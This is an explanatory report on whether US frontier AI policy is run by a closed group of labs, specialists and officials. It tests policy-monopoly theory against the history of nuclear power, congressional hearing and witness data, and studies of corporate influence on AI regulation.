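# Whether frontier AI is governed by a closed group of companies, specialists and regulators

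## What a closed policy subsystem is and how to test for one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and people in the field call these companies labs. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs CAISSI, a testing center that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name in 2026. Congress, the White House and state legislatures also make or try to make rules for these models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, tests models. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024.

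Frontier AI is technical, and the labs hold much of the knowledge officials need to write sensible rules. Political scientists have studied this arrangement in nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco. The vocabulary they developed helps distinguish how few people make the rules from whether those rules serve the companies, two questions people often confuse.

### Subsystems, monopolies and issue networks

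A policy subsystem is the set of people and organizations that regularly make policy on one subject. Subsystems exist because no government can attend to everything at once. Drawing on Herbert Simon's work on organizations, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that Congress and the president handle prominent issues one or a few at a time. Thousands of other issues move forward simultaneously, each among its own specialists and mostly out of public view. Since most issues spend most of their time in subsystems, finding one for frontier AI would be unremarkable, and the harder question is whether it is closed.

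The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described closed policy subsystems in a 1991 article and a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They called such a subsystem a policy monopoly. It consists of an institution that makes policy on a subject and limits who can take part, and a powerful idea that justifies the institution. The idea usually appeals to something few people oppose, such as progress or economic growth.

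That idea is a policy image, the way people commonly understand a subject. A subject can have several images, and *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), a textbook chapter on the theory, gives the example of smoking. Governments that see smoking as a health problem restrict tobacco, while those that see it as a source of jobs and exports support the industry. Insiders can protect a favorable image by presenting the subject as dull, already solved, or too technical for anyone without training.

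A venue is a body with authority to decide, such as a committee, an agency, a state legislature or a court. The United States has many, and their jurisdictions overlap. People who lose in one venue can try another where a different image of the subject prevails. Political scientists call this venue shopping. The losers can also appeal to the general public, but a judge or a committee chair may respond to an argument that would not interest most voters, so a monopoly can break without a great public outcry.

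Hugh Heclo described a contrasting arrangement, the open "issue network", in a 1978 essay. Scholars at the time often wrote about "iron triangles" of an agency, a congressional committee and an interest group. *American Nuclear Energy Policy, 1945–1990* (2011), a review essay, attributes the closeness of such groups to frequent contact, similar sources of information and a common ideology. Heclo thought that scholars who looked only for triangles missed the open networks forming around those triangles. In an issue network, people come and go, barriers to entry are low, and nobody controls how disputes end. The ability to contribute to the discussion counts for more than money or agreement with the prevailing image.

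Heclo also thought it would be foolish to conclude that networks had replaced the older closed groups. Cairney points out that a closed community can exist within a wide network. This matters for AI because hundreds of people may argue in public while a few settle the text.

### The rise and collapse of the nuclear power monopoly

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their book proposal, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) drew on eight issues and planned a full analysis of one, civilian nuclear power in the United States.

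In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members ran the program, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose 18 members from the two houses oversaw it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) lists the joint committee's unusually strong powers in detail. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and when the House and Senate passed different versions, its own members reconciled them. They saw secret data that other committees could not, and from 1954 they could classify their own papers. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where it kept them, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

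Atomic energy also gained a favorable image. President Eisenhower told the United Nations in 1953 that it could become a boon to mankind. A year later Congress opened the technology to private companies and told the commission both to promote the industry and to protect the public from it, two jobs that proved incompatible. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, write that officials feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain, and feared almost as much that needless rules would kill a young industry. The officials left experts to assess the risks. In 1956 the chairman of the commission's panel of safety advisers told the joint committee that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment."

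The insiders quarreled, but the people in charge agreed throughout on the goal of building more reactors sooner. In 1956 Democrats on the joint committee wanted the government to build six pilot plants, but the commission preferred to rely on private industry, and the bill to build them failed narrowly. The commission also angered the joint committee by approving a new type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its safety panel. Labor unions challenged that permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961.

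Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent.

The first challenges came from experts. In 1967 a task force that the commission had set up at its safety advisers' urging reported that a reactor's containment building might not hold if the core melted and the emergency cooling failed. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the commission funded, estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose of radiation, it would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought this far too high, but the two were insiders and the press listened. Then, in small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971,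 about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the simulated core. The commission tried to conceal the results, even from the joint committee. When they came out, critics had good grounds for arguing that the commission put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety.

Opponents meanwhile took their case elsewhere. In May 1969 Minnesota limited one plant's radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the commission allowed. That December Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their activities and gave environmentalists grounds to sue. On July 23, 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had read its duties under the act far too narrowly, and the commission chose not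 to appeal. That October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the commission would act as a referee from then on and that the industry should fight its own political battles. Hearings on emergency cooling, which began in 1972 and ran for 135 days, put disagreements among the commission's own experts on newspaper front pages.

Congress then dismantled the institutions. In 1974 it split the commission into a research agency and a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the House gave another committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of change "subsystem collapse", in which interests that do not generally support the industry gain a real part in the decisions.

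The monopoly lasted a little over twenty years, and its collapse took about eight more, from 1969 to 1977. The old institutions were already gone by March 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island happened, which many people remember as the turning point. The accident hardened opinion against nuclear power.

A rival explanation is that nuclear plants simply became a bad investment. Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, report that American utilities ordered 231 plants through 1974, then only 15 more, with none after 1977. (Walker and Wellock put the last order in 1978.) Construction costs were high and demand for electricity was falling, and scholars generally accept that both contributed to the decline. Delmas and Heiman argue that the costs were partly political, since lawsuits and changing rules delayed construction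 and led investors to demand higher returns.

Their model places every policy on a line from pro-nuclear to anti-nuclear. Congress has a preferred point on the line and tolerates anything within a certain range of it, because stepping in takes effort. A court that wants stricter policy can push as far as the edge of that range. If it goes further, Congress will overturn the ruling. In the 1970s the range moved toward the anti-nuclear end, and it also grew wider because Congress had become divided. This gave courts much more room to make policy stricter, and opponents of nuclear power took advantage of it.

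France had a substantial anti-nuclear movement too. But ministers set nuclear policy, party discipline kept parliament behind them, and opponents could not use the courts to influence it. France canceled only two plants and eventually got more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with no more than 20 percent in the United States. This suggests that turning people against an industry will not break a policy monopoly unless opponents can also reach a venue with the power to act. But a comparison of two countries cannot settle the matter, and France also had a state-owned utility and little oil of its own.

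### Five tests

A monopoly involves limited access, a shared policy image and control of the deciding venue. If it is working, outcomes should be stable and outsiders should fail. For frontier AI, the evidence on each of these five points can point toward closure or away from it.

Access is limited if the same few companies, specialists and officials are present whenever a decision takes its final form, and if they hold information that others cannot get. It would be evidence against closure if unions, state officials, small companies or hostile critics regularly took part and sometimes changed the outcome. Knowing who saw the draft is more useful than counting who attends public events, which is a poor guide by itself for the reason Heclo gave.

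A shared image favors closure only if it also justifies leaving the subject to insiders. The belief that AI is too complicated for legislators would do that. So might the belief that the country is in a race and must not slow down, which helped the nuclear program in the 1950s. If people with real authority hold competing images, for instance of AI as a public danger or as a threat to jobs, the monopoly lacks a shared idea to support it. Disputes over means matter little, since the nuclear insiders fought bitterly over who should build reactors but never doubted that reactors should be built.

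Control of the deciding venue is the most important of the five. In 1971 many of the old insiders were still in place and the joint committee still had its powers, yet one court ruling forced the commission to change course. Evidence of a closed subsystem would be a single body that has the last word on frontier AI and that labs and their allies staff or steer. If several bodies can each make binding rules, and people who lose in one go on to win in another, it is hard to call the field closed, even if one of those bodies is close to the labs.

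Outcomes are stable when policy moves in small steps in the same direction for years and continues when the party in power changes, as nuclear policy did from Eisenhower to Johnson. Stability is weaker evidence of a closed subsystem than it looks, because policy also stands still when strong opponents block one another, which is closer to the opposite of a monopoly. Sharp reversals are more informative, because a group that controlled policy would have prevented them.

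The last condition is that outsiders have tried to overturn the subsystem's decisions and failed. Unions lost a court case against the agency in 1961 and environmentalists won one in 1971, and the difference is a fair measure of how far the monopoly had weakened. This test can't be applied where nobody has tried. An attempt may also fail simply because most legislators sincerely disagree with it, so the reasons for a defeat matter as much as the defeat itself.

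Frontier AI policy could be closed without anything resembling nuclear power's joint committee. That committee was perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress, and secrecy laws protected it, so nuclear power is a very demanding standard for closure. Pesticide policy is a more ordinary case. The Department of Agriculture, the congressional agriculture committees and the chemical industry ran it together without such laws, relying on public enthusiasm for chemistry. Then two large campaigns to eradicate insects failed badly in 1957, and in 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a contaminated crop. By the late 1960s, Cairney writes, environmental groups had found support in Congress, the courts and the states.

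### Four rival hypotheses

Four accounts of frontier AI policy are plausible enough to compare. It may be a closed monopoly of labs, specialists and officials, or an open issue network. The White House may control it, with everyone else, including the labs, taking part only as long as the president allows it. Or the field may be too new to have any settled subsystem. These accounts imply different results on the five tests.

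| | Closed monopoly | Open issue network | White House control | Field too new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same few insiders at each decision | People come and go | Depends on the president and close aides | Changes from one decision to the next |
| Image | One, favorable to insiders | Several in competition | The president's own | None has settled |
| Deciding venue | One body that insiders steer | Many bodies, none in charge | The executive branch | Unclear or still moving |
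| Outcomes | Small steps in one direction for years | Bargains that shift with coalitions | Sharp turns when the president changes, or changes course | Frequent change with little pattern |
| Outsiders' challenges | Almost always fail | Sometimes succeed | Succeed if they win over the president | Too few to judge, or mixed |

A closed monopoly is easy to confuse with White House control, because in both a few people make the decisions and lab executives may well be in the room. The two differ in who can dismiss whom. If a president can invite the labs in one year and ignore them the next, the labs have access but no monopoly. Baumgartner and colleagues describe the presidency as one of the places an issue goes when it has left its subsystem, which is when large changes tend to happen.

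The idea that the field is too new to have settled deserves more weight than it usually gets. Baumgartner and colleagues allow for subsystems that are still gaining independence, and even the joint committee took time to become powerful. According to the history that the Congressional Research Service relies on, it was fairly passive until 1949, fought the executive branch for influence between 1955 and 1958, and had secured its position only by about 1960. Frontier AI has been a distinct policy subject in Washington since roughly 2023. The weakness of this hypothesis is that almost any evidence can be made to fit it, so it needs a test it could fail. If the same people, venue and image persist through several major decisions in a row, the field has settled, however young it is, and the hypothesis is wrong.

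The answer may also differ between parts of the field. A few specialists could dominate model testing while legislation stays open to many groups.

### Closure, capture and ordinary influence

Closure concerns who takes part in making policy, whereas regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Ordinary business influence is more modest than either, since companies lobby, supply information and win some of the time, as other groups do.

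The three don't always occur together. Nuclear policy in the mid-1950s was about as closed as American policy gets, but it is hard to describe as captured by the utilities, most of which were hesitant to build nuclear plants. According to Walker and Wellock, only five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for plants by August 1955, and the joint committee was impatient for more. Much of the pressure to build came from the government. An industry can also capture policy without closure by outspending everyone else in a legislative fight that is open to all.

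In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a volume he edited with David Moss, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter sets a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it must say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough to dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. An industry's support for a rule is not proof of any of these. Drug companies and patients, for example, both benefit when patients trust approved medicines. Carpenter's earlier work on the Food and Drug Administration showed how a regulator that learns about companies over time, and answers to the public, could end up treating large established firms better without being captured. A frontier lab's support for mandatory testing does not show whether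 it wants to burden smaller rivals, reassure the public, or both.

This standard can miss real cases of capture, because the parties disagree about what the public interest in AI is, and companies seldom write down their intentions where researchers can find them. A failure to prove capture is therefore not good evidence of its absence. But a looser standard would treat every rule that a lab could accept as corrupt.

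It would also overlook how regulators behave under pressure from two sides. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, summarize economist Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, in which an official divides benefits between business and consumers. Whichever side does too badly mobilizes, perhaps by backing a challenger at the next election, so the official keeps the division within limits both sides will tolerate. Business gets some of the benefits, often a large share, without controlling the official.

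How much it gets may depend on how much voters care about the issue. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best on issues of low salience, meaning those the public considers relatively unimportant. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers but very little to most voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had little to gain from mastering the subject, and both they and reporters deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers found it much harder to get their way on executive pay, which does make voters angry.

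Culpepper's argument overlaps with the theory of policy monopolies, since a technical image helps keep voters away. But it does not require a closed group. Labs could win on obscure provisions in an open field because nobody else took part. Such wins are weak evidence of closure, and cases where labs won despite public attention are more informative. The argument may also fit AI less well than it fits takeovers, because the managers in Culpepper's cases mostly wanted the same thing, whereas labs compete and sometimes back opposing rules.

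## Counts of hearings, witnesses and committees

Baumgartner and Jones studied policy monopolies partly by counting congressional hearings. Public records going back decades list each hearing's date, committee and witnesses, so researchers can follow a subject from when a few people controlled it to when they lost control. The number of hearings per year measures attention, and the number of committees holding them is a rough count of venues. The witnesses' employers indicate who has access, and the tone of their testimony, friendly or critical, indicates which policy image prevails. In a monopoly, one or two committees should hear mostly friendly testimony from the same few organizations. As it breaks up, more committees should hold hearings and critics should appear more often.

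### Measuring concentration

A simple count of committees treats one that held a single AI hearing the same as one that held fifty. A better measure is the "effective" number of venues, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each committee's share of the hearings. If three committees hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the hearings, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38, so the effective number is about 2.6. If ten committees share the hearings equally, each square is 0.01, the sum is 0.10 and the effective number is 10.

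The measure is most useful when the shares are very uneven. If one committee holds 91 percent of the hearings and nine others hold 1 percent each, ten committees are involved, but the effective number is 1.2. Such a field would be nearly as concentrated as atomic energy was when every bill went to the joint committee.

But the measure counts hearings and ignores power, so a committee that holds one hearing and writes the law counts for less than one that holds ten hearings and writes no law.

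### The missing series

No published series appears to count AI hearings, or the committees that held them, for the whole period from 2023 to 2026. The most obvious source, the Comparative Agendas Project, grew out of Baumgartner and Jones's work and sorts government records by subject. Its *Datasets* page describes a file of 103,077 congressional hearings, but the file covers 1946 to 2021, before the labs became prominent in Washington.

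Even an up-to-date file could miss some hearings on AI. Each hearing gets only one subject code, according to the *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023), so a hearing on the electricity that data centers use could count as energy and never appear under technology. Such overlap is not rare. EESI (2025), an environmental policy institute, counted 25 hearings on climate, energy and the environment in March and April 2025 and named AI's power consumption as one of their major themes. Jones and colleagues also warn that the latest two years of data may be incomplete and that Congress still withholds some hearings, though far fewer than it once did. Defense has been among the subjects with the most unpublished hearings, so a public count is most likely to miss closed sessions on military AI, which would most resemble the old joint committee's work.

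Other collections are incomplete. *CoCoHD* (2024) contains 32,697 hearing transcripts from 86 committees between 1997 and 2024, so it could be used to count AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2025 or 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* also runs through 2024, but it sorts hearings by committee, not by subject. It excludes roundtables, briefings and subcommittee hearings, although much of the work on AI happens in subcommittees. A Senate count that used the same rules would miss the closed forums on AI that senators held in 2023.

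One online tracker, *Hearings*, follows AI in 2026 but warns that its coverage is partial. It lists any meeting with AI in the title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 it included a hearing about adding justices to the Supreme Court because the House subcommittee holding it also has jurisdiction over AI.

### How many committees deal with AI

The partial evidence suggests that AI hearings are spread across many committees. On January 10, 2024, two Senate committees held AI hearings, one on government services and the other on journalism, according to Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024* (2024). K&L Gates's *Committees on Capitol Hill Continue Debate on Future of Emerging Technologies* (2025) described four hearings within a few weeks in spring 2025, on subjects from military cyber operations to data centers. In October 2025 the lobbying firm BGR Group reported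 that almost every committee in Congress was holding hearings on AI, though it gave no numbers, and described the AI responsibilities of twelve committees, six in each chamber. Lobbying firms have some interest in making Congress look hard to navigate, but the list of jurisdictions is easy to check.

But most of those twelve have little to do with frontier AI. Financial Services looks at algorithms in banking, the two Armed Services committees at weapons and cyber operations, and Senate Energy at permits for power plants. Rules for the most capable models fall mainly to Senate Commerce, which handles safety standards; the two Judiciary committees, which handle liability; House Energy and Commerce; and House Science, which oversees the standards agency that housed the government's AI testing center, then called CAISI. That makes perhaps five venues, and the effective number is lower if they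 share the work unequally. Five is more than atomic energy had, but far fewer than "almost every committee".

Counts of bills have the same problem. The political scientist Heonuk Ha studied 204 AI bills that members of Congress introduced between 2021 and 2024, and described the results in the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Making AI policy* (2025). House members introduced 113 and senators 91. Democrats sponsored about 70 percent. California's members led with 30 bills, but the rest came from across the country. Ha ran short summaries of the bills through a program that groups texts by the words they share, and found five themes: innovation, government operations and online content, research and education, data governance, and health care.

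These results suggest that the field is open, but none of the five themes is the safety of frontier models. Ha chose the number of themes and named them, so a small group of bills on that subject could have been included in a larger theme. Ha also scored each bill's tone from lists of positive and negative words and found Democrats' bills more positive than Republicans'. This does not show that Democrats were friendlier to the labs, since a bill against voice-cloning fraud is full of negative words and a lab might have no objection to it. Introducing a bill is also not the same as taking part in a decision, because any member can introduce one and, as Ha notes, very few of these bills passed.

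Totals from different counts are not comparable either. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI in 2019 and 2020, more than Ha's yearly average for a later and busier period. This is probably because the earlier count included any bill with language about AI, while Ha applied stricter criteria.

### Who testified at the "Oversight of AI" hearings

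*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the fullest study of witnesses. It covers six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under a Democratic majority. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then read 15 hours of testimony in passages of one to six lines, grouped the passages by theme and looked for ideas about AI that industry witnesses and senators shared.

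Leach concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen as industry. But the same paper puts the number of witnesses at 21 and lists 21 in its appendix. Industry's share of the 21 depends on who counts as industry.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses whose only category is the technology industry | 8 | 38% |
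| Adding two professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach places in both academia and industry | 10 | 48% |
| Adding Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who worked at Google and Hugging Face | 11 | 52% |
| Adding Helen Toner and William Saunders, whom Leach describes as formerly in the industry | 13 | 62% |

No way of counting the witnesses in the appendix gives sixteen. Only the broadest count comes close to the share Leach reports, and it includes people who poorly represent the companies. Bengio had signed a public letter asking labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Saunders had left OpenAI and testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". The other eight witnesses were three news and broadcasting executives, four academics and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

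The labs' share was even smaller, as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the only witnesses who ran one. Brad Smith came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and the other five current industry witnesses came from IBM, the chipmaker Nvidia and three young companies whose witnesses testified about faked election videos and audio. The witnesses thus included people from small companies, a state official and several critics, but no one from a labor union, although AI's effect on jobs was already a common worry.

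### Ideas that witnesses and senators shared

Leach found that three understandings recurred in the hearings. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The second is that AI is inevitable. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the genie was out of the bottle, and Blumenthal doubted that development would pause. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies advance the country's values and must stay ahead of Chinese companies. This belief makes light regulation seem patriotic.

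The second and third ideas could justify leaving frontier AI to its builders, as the Cold War did with reactors. It is less clear whether the senators learned them from industry. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised the contest with Chinese values at the first hearing. Leach gives representative quotations but not frequencies, so the study can't show how often senators rejected these ideas, or whether they held them before any executive testified.

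Senators who accepted them still wanted rules. Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush with too few law officers. Leach quotes Dick Durbin on AI's enormous potential, but in September 2025 Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make AI developers subject to product liability, according to BGR Group.

The hearings also show that a witness's tone is a poor guide to which side they are on in AI policy. Altman said at the first hearing that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". A researcher sorting testimony into friendly and critical might have to count the head of a leading lab as a critic. Two years later Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and all four urged a hands-off approach. The reporter Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*,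 noted the change, though Altman was equally an insider at both hearings.

### The same witnesses before different committees

Hearings in many committees would add little openness if each committee heard from the same people. Altman and Smith each testified before both Judiciary and Commerce, and every witness at the May 2025 Commerce hearing came from industry.

Other committees heard from different people. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a 2023 House Science Committee hearing lists as witnesses a venture capitalist, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, a Harvard researcher, and the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of them testified at the six Judiciary hearings. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a joint House and Senate hearing on AI and economic growth lists a computing official from a national weapons laboratory among the witnesses.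 But different witnesses had sometimes worked for the same organizations. Toner, who testified to the Judiciary subcommittee, worked at the Georgetown center, and Mitchell had worked at Hugging Face. A good count would therefore track employers as well as names, but nobody appears to have published one for AI.

Witness lists also depend heavily on which party holds the majority. At a House Energy and Commerce hearing on May 21, 2025, under a Republican majority, the witnesses included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an investor and the free-market R Street Institute. According to R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*, the Chamber and the institute warned against strict AI laws, while one witness for the Democrats defended the states' right to pass them. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of 16,130 hearings from 2003 to 2022, lists 69,149 witnesses,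 or about four per hearing. With panels this small, a chair can change the apparent balance on a subject by changing two invitations. One-sided panels are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting monopoly than they seem, because a new majority can replace them.

### Invitations, attention and influence

Testifying at a hearing does not give a witness a share in the decision. *C-QUERI* was built partly to find out when hearings involve real deliberation and when members use them to send signals to their own side. The hearing of May 21, 2025 seems to have been used for signaling. The committee had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill in mid-May, so the witnesses were discussing a choice it had already made. R Street Institute supported such a ban. Witnesses who favored the ban dominated the panel, but six weeks later, on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from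 the bill.

People can also influence Congress without being invited. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether public attention to AI came before attention from Congress. Schiff collected 4.9 million tweets by the public with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used a keyword search to identify those about innovation, ethics or competition between countries, then used statistical models of weekly changes to estimate which group led.

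When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets that week, 22 percent above the baseline. The effect of congressional tweeting on public tweeting was only about 2 percent. Attention to innovation followed the same pattern, with a 20 percent rise in Congress. The estimate for competition between countries was close to zero. The estimate for ethics was 13 percent, but it was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or as large as the one for innovation.

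This is modest evidence against the claim that the group is closed. An earlier study of 100 policy topics, by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, found that the general public did not lead Congress, so Congress was if anything unusually responsive on AI. But the people who tweet about AI don't represent the general public, some outside event may have moved both them and Congress at once, and the data end three years before ChatGPT. Tweeting about AI also doesn't commit a member of Congress to any action.

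Ethics may have reached Congress by another route. It came up in about 5 percent of the public's AI tweets but 28 percent of those from members of Congress. Among members, the share rose from almost nothing in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. Ordinary users can hardly have been the main source of that interest. Academics and advocacy groups are more likely sources, since they were pressing the issue at the time. An earlier study by Schiff, *Looking through a policy window* (2023), found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in getting policymakers to talk about it. They were less successful in changing policy, because the government kept its conventional strategy of promoting innovation and added their concerns to it.

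## Studies of company influence based on interviews, news reports and public comments

Companies do much of their policy work outside public hearings, either in private or before a hearing is scheduled. Researchers have looked for evidence of this work by interviewing people who work on AI policy, classifying news reports, and examining written comments to agencies. These studies bear on whether officials depend on companies for their knowledge of AI. Such dependence could keep a subsystem closed without any formal barrier to entry.

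Much of the work draws on the idea of information capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) argued that Congress and the courts had failed to make anyone filter the information sent to American agencies, which gives participants a reason to send too much. A shorter version a year later added that some legal doctrines meant to make agency decisions more transparent had made them less so. Agencies receive so much complex material that only well-informed insiders can follow their decisions, which can exclude most people from a process that is formally open to everyone.

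*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any way companies shape what officials know. The term covers agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions people discuss), information management (withholding facts or releasing only convenient ones), and the flooding that Wagner described, which the paper calls information overload. Withholding and flooding are opposite tactics, so evidence that companies don't use one is only weak evidence about whether they use the other.

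### What policy experts reported in early 2024

Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four from European Union and British organizations. The team did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company that builds general-purpose models.

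Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI at the time.

| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer discussion toward some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, hold dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers, who may then influence officials |
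| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models or publicize favorable ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content, co-host events with news outlets, build ties with journalists |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more material than they can assess |

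Several interviewees said companies set the agenda through argument, telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. Others pointed to voluntary measures that could become the starting point for law, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company set its own safety rules for more capable models. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images let companies avoid discussing police and military uses.

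The former congressional staffer said that companies also liked to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to. A British policy expert said that such discussions turned a political issue, in which many groups have a stake, into a technocratic one. Insiders in nuclear power relied on a similar policy image when they left decisions about acceptable risk to competent judgment.

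One interviewee said that advocacy worked partly because elected officials thought it would look rude to refuse to meet a lobbyist. The same interviewee thought that the appearance of industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer to it. Trade associations help create that appearance. If the interviewee is right, open disagreement among the labs should reduce every lab's influence.

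Companies can capture academic research without paying anyone to change their mind. Universities lack the computing power to study large models, so researchers often need a company's help, and their work may drift toward what the company finds useful. Companies can also promote academics who already agree with them. Status can also give companies influence. One interviewee had heard executives dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and another thought politicians simply wanted to be near a "cool tech CEO". Two of the seventeen interviewees noted that news outlets can be very hostile to technology companies.

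These counts reflect the interviewees' perceptions, specifically which channels they recognized from a list. Agenda-setting is such a broad category that almost any attempt at persuasion fits it. Advocacy groups also try to set the agenda, but Wei and colleagues asked only about companies, so they cannot say whether companies do it more successfully.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them, an economist, doubted that rules would add much of a barrier when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Carpenter's standard of proof begins with a statement of what the public interest requires, but the experts interviewed disagreed about that and named 14 different goals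 for AI regulation.

The interviews took place a year before Donald Trump returned to office. Nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the interviewees were describing a debate over whether to regulate at all. Their answers cannot show which channels of influence matter once a president has taken a firm position.

### Patterns in news coverage

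*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers the period up to March 2025 and relies on published reports instead of memory. The team listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, based on ten months of weekly discussions and on research into industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters. To find them, the team searched Google News for articles on AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain during three periods. The first ran from October 2023 to February 2024 and included the first global AI summit, in Britain, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other two covered the time around the summits in South Korea in 2024 and France in 2025. The search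 returned 24,629 results. The team kept Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "openai", "antitrust", "summit" or "policy", picked 181 that looked relevant, and sampled 75 of those.

The 100 articles contained 249 instances of the patterns, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven articles contained none. The most common kind was influence over public debate, such as hyping a technology or playing down its risks. The second most common was what the team calls "elusion of law": 17 percent of the articles described companies disregarding existing laws, and 14 percent described companies interpreting them in contentious ways. Arguments that could justify capture appeared in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent) or amounts to red tape (15 percent).

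Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 and 5 percent. The figures differ because the researchers who supplied the forum's articles were looking for such stories, while Reuters was reporting the news, and routine lobbying is seldom news. These figures therefore don't measure how often companies influence policy.

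The Reuters sample has its own bias. Reporters cover the speeches about innovation and regulation that executives and ministers give around a summit, and an article with a company's name and the word "regulation" in its title will often include the company's complaint about the regulation. Such a sample also misses the quiet months when officials draft rules. To estimate how often companies get their way, a researcher would need a list of decisions, including those that no newspaper covered and those that companies lost.

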